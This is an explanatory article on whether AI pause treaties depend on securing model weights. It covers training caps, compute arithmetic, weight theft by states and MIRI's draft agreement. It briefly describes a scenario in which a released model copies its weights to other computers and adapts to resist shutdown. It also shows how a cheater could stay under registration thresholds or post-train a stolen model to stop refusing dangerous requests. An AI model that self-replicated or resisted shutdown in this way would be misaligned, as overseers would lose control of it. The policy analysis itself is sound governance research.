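# Model weight security as a condition for enforceable AI pauses and treaties

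## Model weights, training caps and the agreements proposed so far

An AI pause is an agreement among governments, or a law within one country, that temporarily stops or limits the training of more capable AI models. No such international agreement exists, but researchers have drafted proposals. These focus mainly on the specialised chips needed for training. Signatories would gather their chips in known places and let inspectors check how they are used. Models that developers have already trained pose a separate problem because a finished model is a computer file. Its holder can copy it, publish it, lose it to a thief, or run it in secret with a small fraction of the chips used to train it. Model weight security is the protection of those files. Supporters of a pause disagree with one another, and with their critics, about how much a pause depends on it.

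### What weights are and how developers make them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The model weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The program that applies them is short by comparison, and much of it is public knowledge, so most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one is in the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

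The first training run starts from random weights. The training software feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this across trillions of words, for weeks or months, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Chips fail during a run of that length, so engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals and restart from the latest one after a crash. By the end of a run the developer may have a series of checkpoints, and the later ones are working models only a little weaker than the final version.

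The first run produces a model that continues text. Post-training, which means further training of an existing model, teaches it to answer questions, write software and decline dangerous requests. Developers post-train on examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, and tasks that a program can mark automatically. This usually takes far less compute than the first run, though developers have been using more compute for it. They can post-train the same checkpoint many times for different purposes. Anyone else who obtains the file can do the same, and may train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

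Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. The weights stay fixed, and producing each new piece of a word takes at most about two operations per weight, or two trillion operations for a model with a trillion weights. Training repeats that calculation over an enormous body of text and also computes corrections to the weights. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the same model then runs on a single cluster of only a few.

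Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, but a rough check supports his contrast. He puts the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download for free, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nvidia's H200, a chip that the United States lets Chinese firms buy under licence, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200s can hold the whole file, and sixteen leave ample room for the working data.

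Sixteen chips would serve only a modest number of users at once. A company with millions of customers runs many copies of its model on many thousands of chips, so a thief with a small cluster would get the model's abilities but could do far less work with them. That difference matters a great deal for some purposes. Developers have found that a model often solves harder problems when it runs for longer on each one, and Barnett allows that if dangerous performance takes very long runs, it may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. He also warns that training and inference are sharply distinct only under current methods of building AI. A model capable of AI research could speed up the development of its successors through inference alone.

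### How a training cap works

A training cap is a rule that bans training runs above a stated number of FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication, and the training compute of a model is the total over the whole run:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as a benchmark, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in training. A developer that ran 10,000 of them for 90 days at 40% of their top speed would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the total would be 3 × 10²⁶.

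Counting operations rather than chips or days closes some obvious loopholes, because a developer who doubles the chips and halves the time reaches the same total. Other chips count according to their speed, which is why proposals often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100. The total is also known before a run begins, because the developer has to plan it, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model and its weights exist. Small hidden clusters worry the designers of a cap less than large ones because 100 H100s would need nearly 25 years to do the work that 10,000 do in 90 days.

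FLOP is only a proxy for capability, and better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Barnett cites estimates of that reduction ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. If a cap stayed unchanged for two years, a developer just under it could build a model that would have taken 9 times as much compute at the start by the low estimate, and 3,600 times as much by the high one. This wide range makes it hard to choose a cap. Developers might also learn to split one large run across many clusters, each smaller than the size inspectors monitor.

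For these reasons, the proposals add other rules to the cap. Barnett's version follows a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025, with its thresholds in FLOP. States would ban training above the threshold and move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would track chip production so that new chips go only to those sites, and use monitoring that can distinguish training from inference. They would also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes training across scattered clusters easier. Each state would apply these rules domestically and let the others verify compliance. A pause regime consists of a cap and its inspections, monitoring and penalties.

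The scheme relies on chips being physical and fairly conspicuous. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres, which outsiders can check to some extent using satellite images and power infrastructure. Inspectors can enter, and if they trust no other method, they can ask the operator to disconnect the chips and confirm that they have no power. The count would miss some chips, because smuggling leaves no formal records, governments might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, and armed forces may refuse to open their sites. Barnett nonetheless thinks that tracking is feasible for now, but that it gets harder as chips spread to more owners and countries.

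Inspectors have much less to work with when they are looking for a file. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, and the original stays where it was. Finding one copy doesn't tell an inspector how many others exist. Developers routinely make many copies, since training spreads instances of the weights over different hardware and leaves checkpoints behind. The holder is also the party best placed to withhold a copy. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites, as a precedent for inspections between rivals who distrust each other. But START inspectors were counting missiles and bombers, so the precedent applies far better to chips than to weights.

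### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has accepted a training cap. Many employees of AI companies called for a slowdown during 2026, and Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, did the same in September. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers and more international cooperation, to pace development rather than halt it. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed him. President Donald Trump dismissed the worries as a "hoax". China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. But Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on technology exports to China, and the ministry's remarks left open whether Beijing would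 accept a limit binding both countries. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay against a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by demanding an urgent pause, VOA reported.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation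 and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips over Chinese objections. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the forum that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", yet on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA reports that no written statement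 from the talks includes this. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In the United States, six companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. On 3 December they agreed with officials to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern the monitoring of models' behaviour, and none of them limits training or covers the custody of weights.

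### The models that already exist

If governments agreed on a training cap, it would apply to runs that have not yet started. Every model that existed when the agreement was signed would remain, along with its checkpoints, on its developer's servers and, for open-weight models, on computers around the world. Governments would still have to decide what the agreement should do about these models.

Barnett's regime lets people keep using existing models, which reduces the economic and political burden of the pause. This depends on his assumption that no existing model is "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that could be modified into either. If any existing model meets this definition, the regime must also monitor inference, down to clusters small enough to run the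 model, which Barnett expects may be prohibitively difficult. He also concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments would therefore have to sort existing models into safe and unsafe without a reliable test, and a model they had classed as safe might become unsafe after further post-training.

A cap would also keep existing weights valuable for longer. While training continues, a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. Under a cap that holds, the best model at the time of signature could stay near the top for years, and so could a stolen copy. A government could then get around the agreement through exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of their holder's systems, while following every rule about chips.

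Some people conclude from this that weight security is a precondition of any pause. Others want governments to stop training early, before there are weights that need such protection, or to slow development under mutual monitoring while sharing research. Sceptics doubt that securing weights would change much, given how many capable models are already public. People also disagree about how a treaty should treat existing models. It could let holders keep them unconditionally, or require holders to declare them, place them in joint custody, or destroy them. Declarations depend on holders being honest about copies that inspectors cannot see, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

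## The case that a training cap fails if trained weights can be stolen

Suppose the United States and China sign a training cap and both obey it. Inspectors count the chips, no developer starts a larger run, and the best model on the day of signature is still the best two years later. Then one country's intelligence service copies that model's weights from a developer's servers in the other country. The country that took the weights has broken no rule about chips or training runs, but it now has a model that the cap forbids it to train. The other country gave up two years of progress in exchange for restraint that it did not get. People who call weight security a precondition for any pause argue from cases like this one.

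### From a copied file to a failed agreement

A trained model's weights store the results of its training. Copying them uses no training compute, so a rule that limits training FLOP does not cover the transfer. The thief also avoids most of the cost of development, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for a closed model, one whose weights its developer keeps private. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, an adversary who has the weights can reproduce the model's abilities and bypass the research behind them.

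Once the stolen weights are on the thief's own chips, the developer can't withdraw access or see the prompts. The thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push companies to release models with care. The thief can run the model as it is, train it to stop refusing requests, or use it for AI research.

Whether theft defeats the agreement depends on what the signatories wanted from it. If they wanted to preserve the balance between them, theft upsets it as soon as the thief has a copy. If they wanted to prevent AI more capable than any that exists today, theft alone doesn't defeat the agreement, because the thief has only matched the frontier. It does so only if the existing model is already dangerous in the wrong hands, or if the thief can use it to build something better without a large training run. Barnett assumes that no existing model is dangerous in either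 sense. If he is right, the signatories lose their relative positions but keep most of the safety they gained from the agreement. If he is wrong, or if governments agree to a cap only after a few more generations of models, a theft could take away that safety too.

The argument also depends on theft being likely, but there is little public evidence on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it warned that current protection may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that theft is rare, because a successful spy has good reason to keep quiet and the victim, who still has the original weights, may not notice.

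### The shortcut in numbers

We can estimate how much work a thief saves by comparing a proposed training cap with the compute used to train a frontier model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times that cap, to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025.

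Now take a developer who wants to cheat without attracting inspectors. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues on which Barnett builds would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Sixteen is therefore the most that the cheat could keep in one place without registering. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is coarse but fast. If the cheat gets half of that speed in practice, the sum is:

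16 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second, or about 5 × 10²³ per year

At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years, and a run of Grok 4's size takes about a thousand years. The assumptions favor the cheater. Both times would double with 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for training.

By comparison, a thief could copy a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection in about two hours. Sending it at a thousandth of that speed to avoid notice would take about three months. These figures leave out the time needed to get in, which may be months or years, and the operation may fail. Even so, a cheating party would be choosing between an espionage operation of uncertain length and a computation that no one involved would live to see finished.

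Adapting the stolen model also takes little compute. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), three times as many as inference. To train a model with a trillion weights on 100 million tokens, enough for many thousands of example answers, the cheat would need 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about ten hours on the same 16 chips. Memory would be the tighter limit, so the cheat would probably train a small add-on to the model and leave the original weights unchanged.

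The thousand years shrinks quickly if the cheat can hide more chips. The large run would take about 16 years with 1,000 hidden H100s, 19 months with 10,000, and two months with 100,000. A state that could hide 100,000 chips would have little need to steal weights, but it would already have defeated the inspectors. A looser cap also narrows the gap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed agreements, and the highest cap it reports is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge. Grok 4's training run used 20 times that much compute.

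### What a pause does to the value of a stolen model

During a race, newer models soon overtake a stolen one, and training an equal model from scratch also gets cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that better algorithms and chips together cut that training cost by a factor of about four each year.

A cap that holds would largely stop new models from overtaking existing ones, though developers could still improve those models through whatever post-training the agreement allowed. An intelligence service planning a two-year operation could therefore expect the stolen weights to still be valuable when it got them, and it would know which model's weights to target. The cap would also remove the legal alternative to theft, which is for a government that wants a better model to pay its companies to train one. The government would then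 have to go without, train in secret or steal.

Algorithmic progress weakens a training cap by cutting the compute that a secret developer needs to match the frozen frontier. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for this reduction. The table applies both ends of that range to the thousand-year run on 16 H100s.

| Time since the cap took effect | No algorithmic progress | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | Compute needed falls 60 times a year |
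|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 330 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | 1,000 years | 110 years | 3 months |
| 3 years | 1,000 years | 37 years | 2 days |

At the slow rate, a stolen copy beats a hidden training run for many years. Even after five years, the cheater would need about four more to train an equal model on 16 chips. At the fast rate, a stolen copy offers little advantage after two years, but the cap also does little by then, since anyone with 16 chips could train a frontier model in a few months. Barnett's estimates describe a period when companies were spending heavily on research. A pause regime that restricted such research would presumably lower the rate, so theft would matter most in the regimes that were otherwise most effective.

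The calculation is different for a rival state with a large stock of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause when one is six months behind the other, while the computing capacity of both doubles every six months. If the follower trains in secret from the start, it reaches the leader's frozen position in 12 months. If it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74 months, because by then it has far more chips. The leader has to notice and respond before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, once the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than cooperation is worth to the countries.

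Gan's model lets the follower learn from the leader's published and leaked ideas but does not include theft of weights. Adding theft by hand suggests that a follower that stole the leader's weights on the first day would save 12 months, and the leader would lose all the warning time it had counted on. The same theft at month 24 would save less than six months, so a stolen copy becomes less useful as the pause goes on if the follower's chip stock keeps growing. Theft wouldn't necessarily end cooperation. Gan finds that two countries of equal capability can keep an agreement if a cheat would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. He takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact figures.

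Ord raises a different doubt. If developers stop enlarging their training runs and get better results by letting models compute for longer on each problem, a thief who steals the weights still has to pay for that computing. At the scale on which companies now run their leading models, the bill would be much larger than the cost of training the model. A training cap would push developers in this direction. This would be a serious obstacle for a thief who wants to run thousands of copies as AI researchers, but a much smaller one for a thief who wants a few good answers about a weapon. Ord's fourfold annual fall in value also depends partly on better chips, which a working chip-tracking system would keep from the thief.

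### Weight security in the proposals

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, compared the technical measures that five plans for a halt would require. They concluded that limiting access to models, through security and restrictions on open release, is essential for most of the plans, because control might become impossible once models had spread. They graded the technological readiness of weight security as medium, meaning that it would take significant effort to implement. They described all their grades as preliminary.

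Two plans from Barnett and colleagues show how much the need for security depends on timing. In one, world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. Governments then have to keep the most capable models from spreading and may have to police inference as well as training. In the other, leaders stop the production of new AI chips before the world has enough of them to make dangerous AI. Rivals can easily confirm that a factory is idle, and Barnett's team thinks the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips. Theft of a present-day model would probably do little damage to that plan.

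Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that monitoring inference works only if it covers every running copy of a model. The promising method they see is to confine the weights to a few sites, such as the data centre where the developer trained the model. They say this may be the only chance to monitor inference at all. The protection would have to hold against insiders, and another party would have to be able to verify it. Under a treaty, the insiders include the government of the country where the model is held, so keeping out foreign hackers would not be enough. They warn that security against the most capable states could take many years to build.

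Miotti's draft treaty addresses stolen weights through a legal ban. It would have signatories prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap, for both civilian and military purposes. A government that held a stolen copy of Grok 4 would be in breach even if it never ran the model, and so would the United States for as long as xAI kept the original. But the draft's reporting duties concern large concentrations of advanced hardware, which a thief doesn't need to store or run a stolen model. The draft mentions information security only among the example safeguards for weaker systems, those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP. That makes sense if signatories get rid of every system above the cap, but if they keep any, the treaty prescribes no protection for the models most worth stealing.

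Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, under which developers could keep training above a compute threshold while outsiders audited their models, information security and risk management. National AI safety institutes would judge the results, and governments would have to halt any project whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. The security audits follow practice in other dangerous industries, such as American regulators' cybersecurity inspections of nuclear power plants. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce the audits before any treaty exists. They also found security requirements in several other proposals, partly because an intruder with a model's code and weights could remove its safety filters and train it further. These proposals require developers to protect their weights to be allowed to continue, but none makes that protection a test of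 whether governments should sign.

The most urgent demands for weight security come from researchers who expect AI to speed up AI research. In *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that it matters if someone steals a model able to replace an entry-level AI researcher. He writes that such models are fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks, so they could accelerate AI research considerably, and the danger might grow a great deal if less careful or hostile actors obtained them. He adds that thieves may take a model for its commercial value and spread its knowledge of biological weapons as a side effect. The strictest demand is for SL5 by the time AI makes AI research ten times as fast. SL5 is the top of a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND and means protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

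### Security first, or security as well

Some of these writers want security to accompany an agreement, while the reasoning of others comes close to making it a precondition. The strong claim is that governments should sign no agreement until they have secured the frontier weights, and the weak claim is that better security improves any agreement they sign. Barnett and colleagues take a position between the two. They call limits on access essential for most plans, but a plan can require a measure without requiring that it come first.

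Simple arithmetic shows how much the strong claim demands. Let G be what a government gives up by pausing, S the value of the safety it gains if its rivals keep to the deal, and p the chance that a rival steals the frontier model and uses it in a way that wipes out that safety. The pause is worth joining if

(1 − p) × S > G

If the safety gained is worth four times the progress given up, the government should join unless the chance of such a theft is above 75%. If the rival's use of the stolen model also does as much harm as the safety is worth, the break-even chance falls to 37.5%. But rivals also steal during races, so only the extra thefts caused by the pause count against signing.

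The strong claim depends on three assumptions. The first is that ruinous theft is likely, or that the benefits of a pause barely outweigh its drawbacks even when everyone complies. The second is that no other safeguard, such as control over small clusters, would stop the thief from using the stolen weights. The third is that security will arrive soon enough to be worth waiting for. If it takes many years, as Scher and Thiergart fear, developers will go on training in the meantime, and the models will be far more dangerous by the time they can be secured. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft by Scher and colleagues, concludes from the same difficulty that governments should not wait for security but should halt training before any model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone.

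The weak claim requires only that theft is possible, that it does some harm, and that the benefits of protection outweigh its drawbacks. One drawback is secrecy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that weight theft would complicate global coordination, but they also ask whether strong security might be bad because it hides each country's work from the others. The question matters most where no treaty exists and states restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In that situation, they think, security has to keep out terrorists and criminals while still letting rival governments see in. A treaty with inspectors would reduce the conflict between security and openness, because rivals could rely on inspections instead of spying.

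Barnett and Scher also think that protecting algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that reduce the compute needed for training, is more neglected than protecting weights. If a thief stole methods that cut the compute needed to train a model like Grok 4 by a factor of 500, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough, and Miotti's cap would allow it.

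## The case for stopping before dangerous weights exist

If securing frontier weights will take many years, governments can either wait for that security or halt development before anyone trains a model that needs it. MIRI, the institute where Barnett works, favors a halt because its researchers think nobody can reliably contain a dangerous model once its weights exist. Under such a halt, people could keep running today's models, which those researchers consider too weak to cause a catastrophe.

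The danger they mean is artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They expect that anyone who built it with present methods would lose control of it, and that humanity would probably not survive. The argument about weights doesn't depend on that forecast, because it applies to any model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running.

### Why the limit falls on training

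MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement explains that the agreement is designed around policing the hardware needed for training because software is much harder to police than nuclear weapons.

A developer that trains a dangerous model and then regrets it can't prove to other governments that no copy survives, so those governments would have to watch every cluster able to run the model for as long as it stayed dangerous. If the developer had never trained it, they would need to watch only the much larger clusters used for training.

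No one can say in advance how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, when the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. MIRI therefore wants a cap soon, set well below the level at which it expects models to become dangerous.

The case for stopping early rests on the judgement that stopping too late is the worse mistake, because it may be irreversible, while governments that stop too early lose some benefits but can resume later. The strength of this argument depends on how likely catastrophe is. MIRI's researchers start from the roughly 10% chance of human extinction that many experts give, which they call unacceptable. They admit that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets,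 expose some secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian abuse. Someone who put the risk at one in ten thousand could accept the whole argument about weight files and still think these drawbacks too great to justify a halt.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents fifteen illustrative articles with commentary and describes its numbers as best guesses. Three of them limit training. The last column shows how long an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take to reach each limit, under the assumptions used in the previous section.

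| Total compute | Rule for runs above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run and get approval | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years |

Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train as they liked. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

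Without the limit on post-training, a developer could take a model that predates the agreement and keep training it in instalments, each below the main limit. The draft therefore counts any further training of an older model as post-training and caps it at a tenth of the main limit.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the agreement's low thresholds by arguing that nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model. Low thresholds also leave a margin for better algorithms. The ban therefore starts slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

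Owners would have to move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site within 120 days. Scher's talk in August 2025 put this limit at eight, so the figures seem provisional. According to the draft, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but detection is uncertain at 1,000 and expected to become quite difficult below 100. Finding the smallest clusters the rule covers would therefore depend partly on law-abiding owners, sales records and whistleblowers. At declared sites, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

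The draft restricts research into training methods, as Barnett's version does, and also into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Steady progress in algorithms would erode the cap, but the authors worry more about sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate they assume. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. They concede that a small group working on an entirely different kind of AI might escape notice.

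An Executive Council would govern all this, with the United States and China as its first members, each holding a veto. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, had a world agency and a council of fifteen that decided most questions by majority. The newer arrangement fits the way power is distributed, but a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on sanctions and on its intelligence services, which have a formal role under the draft. As a last resort, the draft accepts cyber operations and even military strikes against facilities that are developing superintelligence.

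### Models already above the line

All these rules concern training, so they don't cover models whose training ended before the agreement took effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download the weights of both. The draft concludes that nobody can feasibly stop people from using such models, but that governments can prevent large modifications to them.

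The second half of that conclusion looks optimistic. An unregistered cluster is a poor place to break the main ban because doing so would take two years, but the same cluster could reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks. Memory would not be an obstacle for gpt-oss-120B, because its roughly 120 billion weights take up 240 gigabytes at two bytes each and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Many useful changes would not break any rule. The previous section's example, further training of a trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens, took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 6% of the amount at which a developer must start reporting. Under the draft, someone could train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests without telling anyone.

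The draft is much stricter about chips than about weights. Each country would file a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. No article requires anyone to list existing models or to protect or delete their weights. Developers would hand over checkpoints of new models in the monitored range on request, but they would have no similar duty for a stronger model from the year before.

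The nearest provisions are in the appendices. One appendix, on steps that governments could take now, recommends better security for AI projects to keep models from terrorists and rogue states. It also recommends common standards with China on open weights where they bear on biological and similar weapons. Another appendix describes a gradual path to the agreement, in which the two countries would exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, expressly excluding the weights.

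These omissions make sense if existing models are harmless, but two parts of the draft fit badly with that assumption. A country that withdraws would have to show that it can no longer deploy "dangerous AI systems, including ASI or systems above the Agreement thresholds" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Read literally, that wording classes DeepSeek-R1 as dangerous, although every signatory may run it. The draft also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, and that treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Miotti's draft, which uses the same figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, follows the precedent more closely because it bans possession of anything above the threshold.

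The draft also leaves a gap in testing. The technical staff could evaluate models produced by declared training or post-training, but the draft gives them no such power over existing models that receive no further training. Yet the draft anticipates that someone might find a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. An existing model could therefore become dangerous without anyone breaking a rule, and the staff responsible for noticing would have no clear right to examine it.

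### How governments could run out of time

MIRI's argument for acting quickly is most developed in Barnett's paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He describes fifteen ways this could happen, sorted into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
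| Loss of control over hardware | | Untracked existing chips; untracked new chips | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Erosion of the training cap | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference | Training across scattered clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of autonomous models | | |
| Loss of political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

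The group on dangerous models is the only one in which every pathway has the worst rating. The first pathway is developing such a model, even if the developer keeps it private. Governments would then have to monitor what the developer runs and watch for theft, and a thief might have taken a copy before they began. The second is release, in which Barnett includes covert theft as well as publication. If only a limited group had the file, the authorities might stop it from spreading further, but they could hardly confirm that they had.

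Barnett's third pathway is the release of a model that can find computers to run on, copy its weights to them and adapt when people try to shut it down. He notes that such a model might spread widely and still be too weak to do much harm. As ways to stop a dangerous one, he cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. He doubts that even these measures would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

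He also maps how one pathway can lead to another, which may be the more useful part of the analysis. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, including every hardware failure and most of the ways a training cap can erode. Once a model exists, it can be released, and the scheme includes no path back. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, without probabilities or dates, so they show which mistakes he thinks would be permanent but not how likely they are.

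Barnett thinks the worst part is that governments would get no warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and the threshold may become visible only after someone has crossed it. He therefore recommends cheap preparations now: tracking chips, keeping their production in few hands, developing methods to monitor their use, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China. None of these would halt AI development. MIRI's draft asks for far more, and Barnett's argument supports the preparations better than it supports an immediate ban. Uncertainty about the threshold is a good reason to keep the option of stopping, but whether to stop today again depends on how likely and how near the danger is.

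### Whether existing models are safe to run

MIRI's plan leaves weights alone because its researchers think nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, though they have said so with varying confidence. According to the draft's notes, from August 2025, existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for running them to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Scher told an audience that month that nobody had trained a dangerous model "to my knowledge". In 2026 Barnett stated outright, without reporting any tests, that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, though he added that the next ones soon could be.

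Developers have trained much stronger models since August 2025 that are considerably better at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. The draft's notes offer little help in judging this change because their test is whether a model can speed up AI research. A model could be a mediocre researcher and still help an attacker take down a power grid. Barnett's wider definition covers any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, so it could include models that the draft's test would miss.

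MIRI's researchers predict a period in which AI can attack critical infrastructure that nobody has yet had time to harden. Their gradual path begins with an American and Chinese promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and elections. But the fifteen articles of their draft agreement contain no such rule, and they mention cyber operations only as a means of gathering intelligence and enforcing the ban. AI hacking ability would also threaten the agreement itself. The researchers already suspect that chip owners could defeat remote monitoring by exploiting security flaws, and a model that finds such flaws quickly would make that easier. It would also help with stealing weights.

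None of this proves that existing models are catastrophically dangerous. A model that can break into a computer can't necessarily cause a catastrophe, defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and Barnett never says how much damage would count as catastrophic. The draft also overlooks that a model may be safe when a company runs it as a service but dangerous if stolen, because a thief can run it without the company's safeguards.

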